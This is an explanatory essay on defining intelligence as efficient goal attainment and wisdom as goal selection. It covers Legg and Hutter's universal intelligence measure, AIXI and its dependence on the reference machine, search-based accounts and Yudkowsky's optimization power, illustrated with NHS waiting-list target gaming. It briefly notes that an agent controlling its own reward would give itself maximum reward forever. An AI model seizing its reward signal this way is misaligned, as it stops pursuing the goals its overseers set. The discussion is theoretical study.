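# Intelligence as efficient goal attainment and wisdom as goal selection: the definitions and their limits

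## The two definitions and the words they depend on

Many researchers in artificial intelligence define intelligence as the ability to efficiently find plans that achieve a given goal. A companion definition defines wisdom as the ability to choose well which goals to pursue, revise or drop. Together, they split practical thinking into goal attainment, which means achieving a goal the thinker takes as given, and goal selection, which means deciding what the goals should be.

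The distinction between attaining goals and choosing them is far older than computing. Aristotle used the word *deinotes*, or cleverness, for the ability to achieve any goal one sets, good or bad. The distinction also circulates as a maxim. *Intelligence vs. Wisdom* (2026), an issue of Farnam Street's popular newsletter, contrasts getting what you want with wanting what is worth getting.

AI theorists had a practical reason to define intelligence as efficient goal attainment. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a single measure for humans, dogs, flies, robots and programs without bodies. These systems pursue very different goals, so a common measure has to be neutral about which goals they pursue. The efficient pursuit of a petty or harmful goal therefore counts as intelligent too. Anyone who accepts this definition needs another word for choosing goals well, and "wisdom"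 is the usual candidate.

### A waiting list

Suppose a hospital manager is told to shorten the waiting list. She can treat more patients, say by opening the operating theatres at weekends, or she can write to everyone who has waited a long time and remove those who do not reply. Both plans shorten the list, and removing names costs much less. If the goal is only a shorter list, removing names is the more intelligent plan under the definition. Calling it a cheat requires an assumption that the instruction omitted, for instance that the list was supposed to shrink because people got care.

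The manager can also ask whether shortening the list is the right goal, which is a question of goal selection. Perhaps the hospital should aim to treat the most urgent cases first, even if the list then grows.

England's National Health Service (NHS) has faced all of this. Its staff check whether people on the waiting list still need treatment and remove those who do not, a process called "validation". The government paid hospitals £33 for each closed entry above an agreed baseline, and the payments for validation came to £32.5 million in 2025–26. Those figures come from the parliamentary answers in *Repeated parliamentary attempts to obtain information on NHS waiting-list validation and removals* (2026), an annex that the Conservative MP Stuart Andrew sent to the statistics regulator. According to the government, more than 85% of removals were completed pathways, meaning referrals that had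 run their course. Hospitals had not reported the other 15% or so as completed, and the government does not publish the reason for each.

In the King's Fund's *NHS performance stats show tireless work of staff to improve patient outcomes*, a statement of February 2026, the health charity's chief executive Sarah Woolnough accepted that removing a name from the waiting list can be the right decision, for example when a condition has resolved. She also pointed out that the list fell by a record 87,000 between October and November 2025, with no significant rise in hospital activity. Some waiting lists have been deliberately manipulated. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, examined nine NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, for its 2001 report *Inappropriate adjustments to NHS waiting lists*. The adjustments affected some 6,000 patients, according to Accountancy Age's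 *NHS waiting lists 'manipulated'* (2001), and ranged from junior staff following an incorrect procedure to deliberate misstatement.

Another finding by the same auditors is more relevant to the question about the target itself. HSJ, a journal for health service managers, reported that one in five of the consultants the auditors questioned had frequently treated patients out of clinical order to meet waiting-list targets. In some cases, routine vasectomy reversals went ahead of surgery for bladder tumours. The doctors moved toward the target by treating real patients, without having to falsify anything, so the problem was the target itself.

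When the manager asks whether the list is the right target, she may mean that a short list is a poor way to get people treated promptly. She is then holding a larger goal fixed and asking what serves it, which is goal attainment one level up. Or she may doubt that larger goal and wonder whether the money would do more good preventing illness than treating it. Even that doubt may rest on a still larger goal, such as a healthy population. Much of the later argument depends on how much of what people call wisdom is left once all such questions are counted as goal attainment.

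### The working vocabulary

An agent is a system that acts, and its environment is everything it acts on and receives signals from. Legg and Hutter use the words this way and assume nothing about what goes on inside either one, so a person, a hospital or a scheduling program can each be the agent. Where the line between agent and environment is drawn affects whether a goal counts as the agent's own. If the manager is the agent, the government's target comes from her environment, but if the agent is the whole health service, the target is one of its own goals, chosen by somebody inside it.

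Legg and Hutter also needed a way to tell an agent its goal without using language, which dogs and most machines lack. They added a reward, a number from the environment that indicates how well the agent is doing, much as a trainer gives an animal treats. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, so in their framework it never chooses its own goal.

A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that it pursues because it helps to achieve another. For most people, health is at least partly a final goal, while a shorter waiting list is clearly instrumental. People lower down in an organization tend to stop treating its targets as instrumental. The minister wants the list shorter so that people get care, but the manager three levels below simply has to shorten it.

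A plan is a course of action that an agent could follow to reach a goal, including what to do if things don't go as expected. Search is the process of coming up with candidate plans and comparing them. It need not be conscious or orderly. Search is hard because there are so many candidates. Twenty patients can be assigned to twenty operating slots in about 2.4 quintillion ways, so a manager who checked a million a second would need more than 70,000 years to check them all. With unlimited time, an agent could succeed by trying everything, and Legg and Hutter observe that this might not take much intelligence. Many definitions therefore include some limit on time or other resources.

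"Cost" means the use of resources. Something is a resource for an agent if the agent could use it toward several goals, and if spending it on one makes it unavailable for the others. An hour in the operating theatre is a resource because an hour spent on a hip operation can't be spent on cataract surgery. This definition comes from a reader's comment under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who defines intelligence as a kind of efficient optimization.

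The commenter concluded that economizing makes sense only for intermediate goals. An agent whose final goals include everything it cares about has nothing else to save its resources for, so it should spend whatever helps. The phrase "at low cost" in the definition of intelligence therefore presupposes that the agent has other uses for its resources. Removing names looks cheap partly because the manager's budget has other uses, and partly because that budget omits the harm to a patient struck off by mistake, which greater skill at economizing would not correct.

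### Where the definitions come from

Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) gathers some 70 informal definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Legg and Hutter found three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these into the definition "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they later turned into a formula.

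The wording of the collected definitions only partly supports that summary. The word "goal" in some form appears in nine of the 18 definitions by AI researchers, including Legg and Hutter's own, in two of the 35 by psychologists, and in none of the 18 from dictionaries and groups. Most of the rest are about learning, reasoning, solving problems or adapting to new situations. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter use a short argument to connect such definitions to goals. They take ten definitions, most of them by psychologists, and note that all ten connect intelligence with succeeding or profiting. Success, they argue, implies some objective, which they leave open because people have different ones. Their definition doesn't need to mention learning and reasoning separately, because an agent without them would fail in many environments.

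The argument is reasonable, but Legg and Hutter picked those ten definitions because they saw a similar perspective in them, which partly explains the agreement. Other entries in the collection fit less well. The psychologist Howard Gardner counted only the ability to solve problems or create products that some culture values, and a scholar named Stoddard listed "social value" among the marks of intelligent activity. Both included the worth of the goal in the definition. Cyril Burt, by contrast, called intelligence a quality "intellectual and not emotional or moral". Psychologists, then, had not settled whether good aims are part of intelligence. Legg and Hutter do not claim otherwise, and they grant that it is hard to argue that any definition is the objectively correct one.

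Legg and Hutter's one-line summary has no term for the resources a system uses, but two older entries in the collection do. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the ability to make optimal use of "limited resources including time" in achieving goals. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, who built early systems for storing expert knowledge, called it the power to find an adequate solution rapidly in what looks to observers like an immense search space. Yudkowsky singled out these two definitions and Legg and Hutter's as the nearest to his own view, and dismissed the dictionary and psychological entries as "black boxes containing human parts". He objected that defining intelligence in terms of understanding or reasoning doesn't help someone who wants to know what those are and how to build them. Like the definitions from Kurzweil and from Lenat and Feigenbaum, the one at the head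 of this section takes resources into account. Breadth, which Legg and Hutter emphasize most, is a separate requirement, and a system can meet either one without the other.

The collection covers only intelligence, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel defines there as "Achieving complex goals in complex environments". In 2009 Goertzel asked what wisdom would be under that definition. He answered that it includes using experience well and being competent at many kinds of goals instead of a few. Above all, he said, it involves attending to longer-term goals and to broader ones, which concern other minds as well as one's own.

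Only this last part concerns the choice of goals. Experience and versatility help an agent attain whatever goals it has, so by the division at the start of this section they belong to intelligence. Breadth and length are also an odd test of a good goal. A manager who looks no further than this quarter's list rightly fails it, but a ruler who plans an empire to last a thousand years passes, and few would call him wise for that. Goertzel's pairing includes goal selection but does not establish what would make one selection better than another.

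### Three uses of a definition

People define words for different purposes, and arguments about intelligence go wrong when they mix these purposes up. A book on definition by the philosopher Hitchcock opens with everyday examples, in which a parent explains an unfamiliar word to a child and a survey designer drafts a question to determine who counts as unemployed. The parent reports ordinary usage, while the survey designer needs a definition that guides measurement. A third purpose, between these two, is to fix the meaning of a technical term by announcing what it will mean from then on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on definitions calls this kind stipulative and treats it separately from dictionary definitions.

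The waiting list illustrates the difference between an ordinary meaning, a technical unit and a measure. In ordinary speech, it means the people who are waiting for care. The technical unit in NHS statistics is the pathway, which runs from a family doctor's referral to the start of treatment, and one patient can be on several. The measure is the published count of open pathways. In July 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official figures in the United Kingdom, judged that the statistics do not yet clearly distinguish patients who were treated from those whom hospitals removed from the list without treatment. This is a serious fault in the measure, but it is no reason to change the ordinary meaning of waiting for care or to reject the pathway as a unit.

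Objections to the definition of intelligence fall into the same groups, and an objection to one use of the definition need not apply to the others. Someone may point out that we hesitate to call a person intelligent who spends great ingenuity on ruining his own life. If so, the definition is a poor report of ordinary usage, but a theorist who has announced a technical sense can accept the point and keep the definition. Someone else may object that nobody can compute the quantity in question for a real system. Yudkowsky concedes that one cannot measure optimization power, his own proposal, exactly on any real-world problem, but he keeps the concept because rough estimates are still possible. The technical use is open to a different objection. If attaining goals and choosing them turn out to be inseparable, a definition meant to separate them fails, however well it matches the dictionary.

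The technical and everyday uses of a word influence each other. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap set four requirements for replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Similarity keeps a technical term tied to ordinary speech, so a theorist cannot, for example, define intelligence as body weight. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, used nearly the same four criteria to defend defining intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", which does not mention success. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply, argues that success at tasks should have a somewhat larger role because this would suit both the way we talk about clever animals and human experts and the research that the definition is meant to guide.

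Measurement causes the most trouble. In discussing machines in *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter do not sort the existing proposals into definitions and tests, because they found a spectrum between the two. The psychologist Edwin Boring had made no distinction at all in 1923, when he said that intelligence is what intelligence tests measure. The matter is still open nearly two decades after Legg and Hutter's survey. Chen (2026) assessed six leading definitions, including IQ testing, reward optimization and learning efficiency, against Carnap's requirements, and judged existing definitions too centered on humans and ill-suited to experiments comparing people and machines.

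## Intelligence as success across many environments: Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter turned their one-line definition into a formula that gives any agent a score between 0 and 1, which they call its universal intelligence. The score adds up the agent's expected reward in every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. Researchers still use it as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a discussion of AI at and beyond the human level, bases its levels of capability loosely on the score, partly because a continuous scale makes sharp thresholds unnecessary.

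### Actions, observations and rewards

In each cycle, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action from a finite list. *Universal Intelligence* illustrates this with a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, how the coins land is the observation, and the dollar is the reward. If the coins are fair, the player should always guess one head, which is right half the time, while "none" and "two" are each right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes the guess.

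Adding up rewards raises a question about time. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 every time. After 100 cycles the first has 90 and the second 36, but the second overtakes it after cycle 640. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count. AI researchers often shrink each reward by a fixed percentage for every cycle of delay. Legg and Hutter rejected this because someone has to pick the percentage, and an agent that discounts by 5% a cycle plans only about 20 cycles ahead. Instead, they admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, however long the interaction lasts. The agent's value in an environment, V, is then the total reward it can expect there:

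V = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

Here r₁ is the reward in the first cycle, r₂ the reward in the second, and so on. E is the expected value, the average over all the ways the interaction might go, weighted by their probability. Quick agents do better in an environment that gives most of its reward early, so the environment also determines how patient an agent should be.

The environment also determines the goal, because it includes the rule that assigns rewards. Chess with a reward for winning and chess with a reward for losing are different environments, and a good agent learns to win in the first and lose in the second. Legg and Hutter concede that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent, since the universe doesn't come with rewards. They include that system in the environment for simplicity. Putting it under the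 agent's control would make the framework meaningless, because the agent could give itself the maximum reward forever, which they compare to a person taking drugs. Someone else therefore selects the goal before the test begins, whether or not a reward counts as the agent's own goal.

### Why simple environments count for more

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same weight in the sum. Equal weights would also defeat the purpose of comparing agents, because by Wolpert and Macready's "No Free Lunch" theorem, all search methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts the same. Edmonds concluded that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem does not apply because their weights are unequal. They are correct, but the ranking of agents therefore depends heavily on the weights.

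Legg and Hutter based the weights on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated rule, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, gives the same four numbers for k = 1 to 4 but gives 58 for k = 5. Examiners who mark 10 as correct are rewarding a preference for simple rules.

To measure simplicity, Legg and Hutter use Kolmogorov complexity, written K. It is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A long record of coin tosses almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record itself will print it. The complexity of an environment is, in essence, the length of the shortest program that simulates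 it. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment of complexity K has the weight 2^(−K). The universal intelligence Υ of an agent π is the sum of weight times value:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every computable environment μ whose total reward stays within 1.

A complex environment can be easy, since it may give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because they want to reward agents for applying Occam's razor, and that depends on how complex the environment is.

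Because each environment contains a goal, the weights also favor simple goals over complicated ones, whether or not the goals are worth pursuing. A goal and its opposite get roughly the same weight, because a short extra instruction is enough to reverse the rewards.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link Legg and Hutter's measure makes between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects its appeal to Occam's razor. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points to a more basic assumption, that environments can be compared and combined into a single number. Anyone who thinks that skill at chess and skill at comforting a friend have no common scale will object to the sum no matter how it is weighted.

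AIXI, an agent Hutter defined in 2000, has the highest possible score. At each step it considers every computable environment, weights each one by its simplicity and by how well it fits the history so far, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Legg and Hutter derived their measure from the theory of AIXI, so AIXI scores highest by construction. No computer could run AIXI, because K is uncomputable. AIXI is also the best agent only on average across environments. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents that start with a good deal of knowledge about Earth do better here than AIXI, which people would not trust to drive them in a car.

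### A specialist and a generalist

Suppose there are only three environments. A specialist is perfect in the simplest one and useless elsewhere, while a generalist does fairly well in all three.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's V | Generalist's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.25 | about 0.244 |

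The specialist wins narrowly, although it fails completely in two of the three environments. This result fits poorly with the phrase "a wide range of environments" in the informal definition. The formula has no separate term for breadth, so success in a very simple environment can make up for failure in many others.

Most real specialists score low because they specialize in something complex. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which can only play chess, an environment with a small weight. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation, and tries a random action one time in ten, scores higher because it picks up simple regularities in a great many environments.

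### The ten-dollar notes

An agent with a high score can still fail badly on a particular occasion. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" He hands over the note if the player says yes and pockets it if the player says no. After a few rounds, an intelligent player has worked out the pattern and says yes every time. In the thirteenth round, a player who says yes gets shot. A dim player who never noticed the pattern may happen to say no in that round and survive.

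Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means taking the actions one would expect to be most likely to succeed, given what one knows. They call the dim player's survival "dumb luck". Their formula supports this conclusion only when one considers environments beyond this game. If the reward includes the rest of the player's life, the dim player has the higher V in this game, so the game adds less to the intelligent player's score than to the dim player's.

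The intelligent player makes up the loss in other environments. Many of them are identical to the fatal game for the first twelve rounds, and in the simplest of these, saying yes keeps earning rewards. A program that includes the gun needs extra bits to describe the exception. If it needs ten, the fatal game has about a thousandth of the weight of the harmless one. For every program that punishes yes in round thirteen, there is one of about the same length that punishes no, so the exceptions roughly cancel out. We can therefore learn little about an agent's intelligence from a single result.

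This defense of the intelligent player assumes that the gun is a complicated exception. What counts as complicated depends on the reference machine.

### Dependence on the reference machine

Choosing a reference machine is like choosing a programming language. A task that takes one command in one language may take a page of code in another. Any reference machine must be universal, meaning that it can run any other computer's programs if given a translator. An object's complexity on one such machine therefore differs from its complexity on another by at most the length of the translator, which is the same for every object. Mathematicians call this invariance, and for many purposes it makes the choice of machine harmless.

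In Legg and Hutter's formula, however, K is an exponent, so a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), which deals with programs that learn to predict, likewise warns that its guarantees keep their form on another machine, but their constants can be large because they grow exponentially with the length of the translator.

Changing the complexities of two environments by one bit each is enough to reverse the order in the table above, even if the agents stay the same. Suppose that another reference machine swaps the complexities of environments A and B. The only environment in which the specialist succeeds now has the weight 1/8, so the specialist's score falls from 0.25 to 0.125. The generalist does equally well everywhere, so its score stays at 0.244, almost twice the specialist's.

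Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine can alter the relative intelligence of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine is simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the effect can be if nothing restricts the choice of machine, which may be the most damaging result about the measure.

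They treat the weights as a prior, the probabilities an agent assigns to different environments before observing anything. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that an agent reaches the maximum score exactly when it acts optimally given that prior. If the prior is strange, the agent that the measure rates as most intelligent will therefore be strange too.

Leike and Hutter constructed a "dogmatic prior". They start with any rule of behavior that a computer could follow, such as always doing nothing. They then define an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule but gives zero reward forever once the agent breaks it, and choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. With this prior, AIXI follows the rule as long as it expects even a small reward from doing so, because it is almost certain that breaking the rule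 would bring zero reward forever. It never learns that it is actually in the normal environment, because the two environments look identical to an agent that follows the rule. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, AIXI could get stuck with a rule that gets only one bit in three right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

The choice of machine matters less for pure prediction. A forecaster sees the right answer whatever it guessed, so for sequences that follow a computable rule, changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors. But an agent that never tries an action never learns what that action would have led to. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists the dogmatic prior as a case in which AIXI fails to converge on the best behavior.

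A similar construction works against the measure itself. Once AIXI's first action is known, one can choose a reference machine that gives nearly all the weight to an environment where that action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum forever. AIXI then scores close to 0, and every agent that starts differently scores close to 1. This is an extreme version of the swap of environments A and B. With the right machine, any computable rule of behavior, even doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective".

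Leike and Hutter also undercut an argument for AIXI's optimality that doesn't depend on how environments are weighted. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent can do better in one environment without doing worse in another. Leike and Hutter proved that every agent is Pareto optimal, because for any agent one can construct an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes a rival for acting differently.

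### Can one rule out the bad machines?

An obvious objection is that nobody would choose a machine rigged in this way. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but a natural machine is hard to define. Markus Müller tried to derive natural machines from how easily universal machines can simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no solution.

Another proposal is to admit only machines that have short translators to and from some standard machine, but this leaves open which machine should be the standard. The requirement also excludes less than one might hope. Suppose a dogmatic machine makes AIXI obey a particular rule whenever AIXI expects more than 1% of the maximum reward. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, the translator that runs the standard machine's programs on the dogmatic machine needs at most seven bits. The translator in the other direction gets longer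 as the rule gets more complex, so machines that favor very simple rules, such as doing nothing, are the hardest to exclude.

Instead of choosing one machine, we could average over all of them. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that, for prediction, such averages yield the same class of priors as single machines do. Someone would also still have to choose the weights for the average.

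A further reply is that AIXI could find out that the threats are empty if it explored more. The theorist Tor Lattimore designed an agent that does explore more, and its average performance approaches the best possible on any reference machine. However, it has to take actions that it predicts will very likely be extremely harmful or dangerous. Even if that were acceptable, improving the agent would leave the measure as subjective as before.

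Leike and Hutter's theorems show that some machines produce absurd rankings, but not that sensible machines disagree much about real agents. Legg and Hutter report that the ranking of their simple learners was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine, though they offer no systematic comparison. That may be enough to support the claim that one agent is far more capable than another, but not their further claim that universal intelligence depends on no subjective criteria.

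### Substitutes for a score that nobody can compute

Even with an agreed reference machine, nobody could calculate an agent's exact score. No program can find the shortest program for every object, because some candidates run forever and there is no general way to tell which. Legg and Hutter do not think this disqualifies a definition. They point to the definition of a random sequence as one without any significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so people apply a finite set of tests. But if passing those tests were the definition, someone could design a regular sequence that passes them all.

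For practical tests, *Universal Intelligence* suggests replacing K with a computable measure that counts a program's running time as well as its length, such as Levin's Kt complexity or Schmidhuber's Speed prior. This fits the intuition that a short program that takes very long to run is not really simple. José Hernández-Orallo had already used Kt in his C-test, which grades letter puzzles by their complexity. The sequence "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9. The sequence "a, a, z, c, y, e, x", which continues with g, has a complexity of 12 because it alternates between two sequences. The test gave plausible results when people took it. Legg and Hutter's main criticism is that the test-taker only observes and predicts, whereas success in the world requires acting on it. A recent version of the C-test, presented in *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), is referenced to large language models.

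Legg and Joel Veness used another method in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). Their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient estimates the score from a random sample of programs, each used as an environment. Random bits produce a given short program more often than a given long one, so simple environments get more weight without the need to compute K. The result still depends on the reference machine.

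*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks. Anyone can compute that score, but someone has to choose the tasks and weights, a decision Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid. They had criticized a rival definition by W. D. Smith for leaving researchers to think up the tests. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) offers a compromise by measuring complexity relative to some given knowledge of the world. Environments that resemble ours then count as simple, so a competent self-driving car gets more credit, but someone must still decide which knowledge to assume.

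### Bacteria, marshmallows and motivation

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, also objects that nobody can list all environments, and concludes that any actual test will be biased toward the ones it includes. He also considers the whole idea of defining intelligence as success in environments too broad. Some viruses infect several host species, tardigrades survive freezing and high pressure, and small jumping spiders hunt different prey in different ways, yet people credit them with little or no intelligence.

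Legg and Hutter make a similar point. If survival or the number of offspring were the measure of success, they write, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. Their formula requires more than survival. For example, one of their test environments rewards the agent for alternating between two actions, and a tardigrade's resistance to cold would not help it do that. Chen's examples are therefore stronger objections to the one-line definition than to the formula, which would presumably give such creatures a very low score.

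Chen also argues that defining intelligence as reward maximization neglects planning, and so overrates a greedy agent compared with a child who waits to get more marshmallows. That is a mistake about Legg and Hutter's measure, because V counts the total reward. Legg and Hutter give the example of a playground slide. Climbing it gives no reward, but sliding down in the next cycle gives more than five times the total reward of resting at the bottom for both cycles. An agent that considers only the next reward mostly stays at the bottom and scores lower. Chen adds that a good outcome may be due to luck instead of foresight. This is a fair criticism of a single marshmallow test, but luck matters much less over a great many environments.

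His point about motivation is harder to answer. A person may play a puzzle game for fun while an AI plays only for points, so comparing their points partly compares what they care about. Universal intelligence has the same weakness, because it assumes the agent pursues the reward. Leike and Hutter describe AIXI's "twin sister", an agent that tries to get as little reward as possible. It needs to predict and plan as well as AIXI does, but it receives the lowest possible score. A low score can therefore mean that an agent lacks ability, or that it is very good at pursuing something else.

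### Why Legg and Hutter leave out efficiency

The formula deliberately does not penalize an agent for the computing power it uses. Legg and Hutter call a resource limit in the definition "either superfluous, or wrong". If limited computing power is an unavoidable part of reality, every real agent faces the limit anyway, so the definition need not mention it. If the limit is avoidable, including it in the definition gives the wrong answer. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to say that the resulting machines were not intelligent because of the resources they used. Legg and Hutter add that we would not think a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

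Legg and Hutter also objected that Smith's definition tests agents only on problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They argue that if a breakthrough allowed agents to solve some problems outside this class, those agents would surely be more intelligent, so the definition should not include such a practical restriction.

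The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that seems intelligent but only looks up its answers in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter reply that they would not care how such a machine worked if it succeeded across a wide range of environments. Leike and Hutter later proved that a table can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing what AIXI would do over a long enough opening period.

The measure does account for how efficiently an agent learns from interaction. An agent that tries every option in the environment uses up cycles in which it could have been collecting reward, so slow learners tend to score lower. But the measure ignores how much computation an agent does between actions, because the environment waits for each one. An agent that computes for a century before every move scores the same as one that makes the same moves immediately.

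Legg and Hutter do consider efficiency important, and they call maximizing intelligence per unit of computation a key goal of AI research. Others, including Yudkowsky, want the definition itself to divide by the resources used. The example of the rat is a good argument against giving extra credit for a small brain, but it is a less convincing argument for ignoring time. A hospital manager who needed 70,000 years to find the best operating schedule would not seem intelligent, yet she would get full marks for the schedule under the formula.

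## Intelligence as efficient search for plans

Legg and Hutter's formula does not include the amount of computation an agent uses, but other theorists treat that amount as central. For them, intelligence is the ability to find a good plan without going through a great many bad ones.

Suppose the hospital manager has to make four decisions in a row, with ten options for each, which gives her 10,000 possible plans. She can test any plan in a computer simulation, and ten of the plans would bring the waiting list down to the target. If she picks plans at random, she will need 1,000 simulations on average to find one that works.

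### Problem solving as search

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, described problem solving in these terms in the 1970s. In their account, a problem consists of a test that recognizes solutions and a generator that produces candidates. Chess has a simple test, checkmate, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves, so players have to come up with possible moves and judge them.

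The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten options at each step, four steps give 10,000 plans and eight give 100 million. Newell and Simon concluded that the task of intelligence is to prevent this explosion, mostly by using knowledge to avoid generating bad candidates. If the manager knows enough to discard all but two options at each of four steps, she has 16 plans left to try. Whether any of them works depends on how good her knowledge is.

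Researchers often measure such reductions in search with the effective branching factor, which *Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact* (2025) uses to compare programs that assemble pieces into a cube. The factor is the number of options per step that would give the total number of partial and complete plans a search produced. Searching through all the manager's plans produces 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 partial and complete plans, so the factor is 10. Keeping two options at each step produces 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31, so the factor is 2.

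Newell and Simon did not think that more search means more intelligence. Grandmasters seldom looked at more than a hundred branches, yet they played better than the chess programs of the day, which sometimes examined a million. Someone who knows algebra can solve 5x + 3 = 2x + 12 without trial and error by removing the unwanted terms one at a time. The equation is still a problem, because someone who does not know algebra would have to guess numbers and test them.

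A good description of the problem can also make search unnecessary. For example, if two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares? Trying every arrangement would take a very long time. But the missing corners are the same color, and every domino covers one square of each color, so no arrangement can work. Newell and Simon suspected that this only moves the search elsewhere, since the solver still has to find the right description.

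All of these savings depend on having a pattern to use. If the manager's ten good plans were scattered at random among the 10,000, nobody could do better than blind search except by luck.

### Optimization power

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Measuring Optimization Power* proposed a way to quantify the result of a search. It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes, according to the preferences of whoever is searching, and a way to measure how many outcomes there are. One then counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved:

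optimization power = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

Optimization power is measured in bits, and each additional bit means a process can hit a target half the size. In an earlier essay, *Optimization*, Yudkowsky wrote that a process with 20 bits of power can hit a target of one in a million. If the manager cares only about reaching the target, all ten successful plans rank equally, and finding any of them requires log₂(10,000 ÷ 10), or about 10 bits. If she also has a favorite among the ten, finding that one requires about 13 bits.

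Optimization power measures how rare a good outcome is, which is different from how hard it is to find. In the comments on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a reader named Toby compared two tasks. The first is to write 10 million binary digits that are all the same. Only two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization power. The second is to write 10 million binary digits that play as a pleasant song when read as an MP3 file. Many more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, yet composing the song seems much harder.

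Yudkowsky replied that people find the first task easy because they immediately see a short program that solves it, and don't notice the work of inventing that program. The first task would be harder for a solver that could only submit random strings and get "right" or "wrong" as feedback. Another reader answered that the first task would again be much easier if the feedback showed how close each attempt came. Difficulty therefore depends on the solver's methods and the feedback it gets, neither of which is in the formula.

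The formula also doesn't measure the resources used in the search. The manager scores 10 bits whether she needed one simulation or a thousand. A commenter under *Optimization* noted that the "best" method by this standard is usually an exhaustive search.

### Dividing by the resources used

Yudkowsky therefore proposed dividing optimization power by the resources used. He drew on a remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who objected to counting lines of code as output rather than as resources used. Yudkowsky had the same objection to rating an AI system by its memory and processing power. His full definition of intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization", where "cross-domain" means that the system can optimize efficiently in many fields.

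Deep Blue played chess well enough to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could do nothing else. Yudkowsky compares it to a bee building hives or a beaver building dams. Neither animal builds what the other does, but a person who watches both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength. Deep Blue was also inefficient, because it examined hundreds of millions of moves per second to compete with Kasparov, who relied largely on recognizing patterns.

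Evolution is broad enough to have produced both the bee and the beaver. Yudkowsky nevertheless ranks its intelligence at zero by human standards, because each of its trials is a real organism that lives or dies, whereas an engineer can rule out a whole class of designs with one calculation. He maintains this ranking in *Optimization* even though nobody can yet build a butterfly, because human engineers use vastly less time and material. He argues that engineers given 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would do far better than biology has. That seems likely, but nobody can run the comparison.

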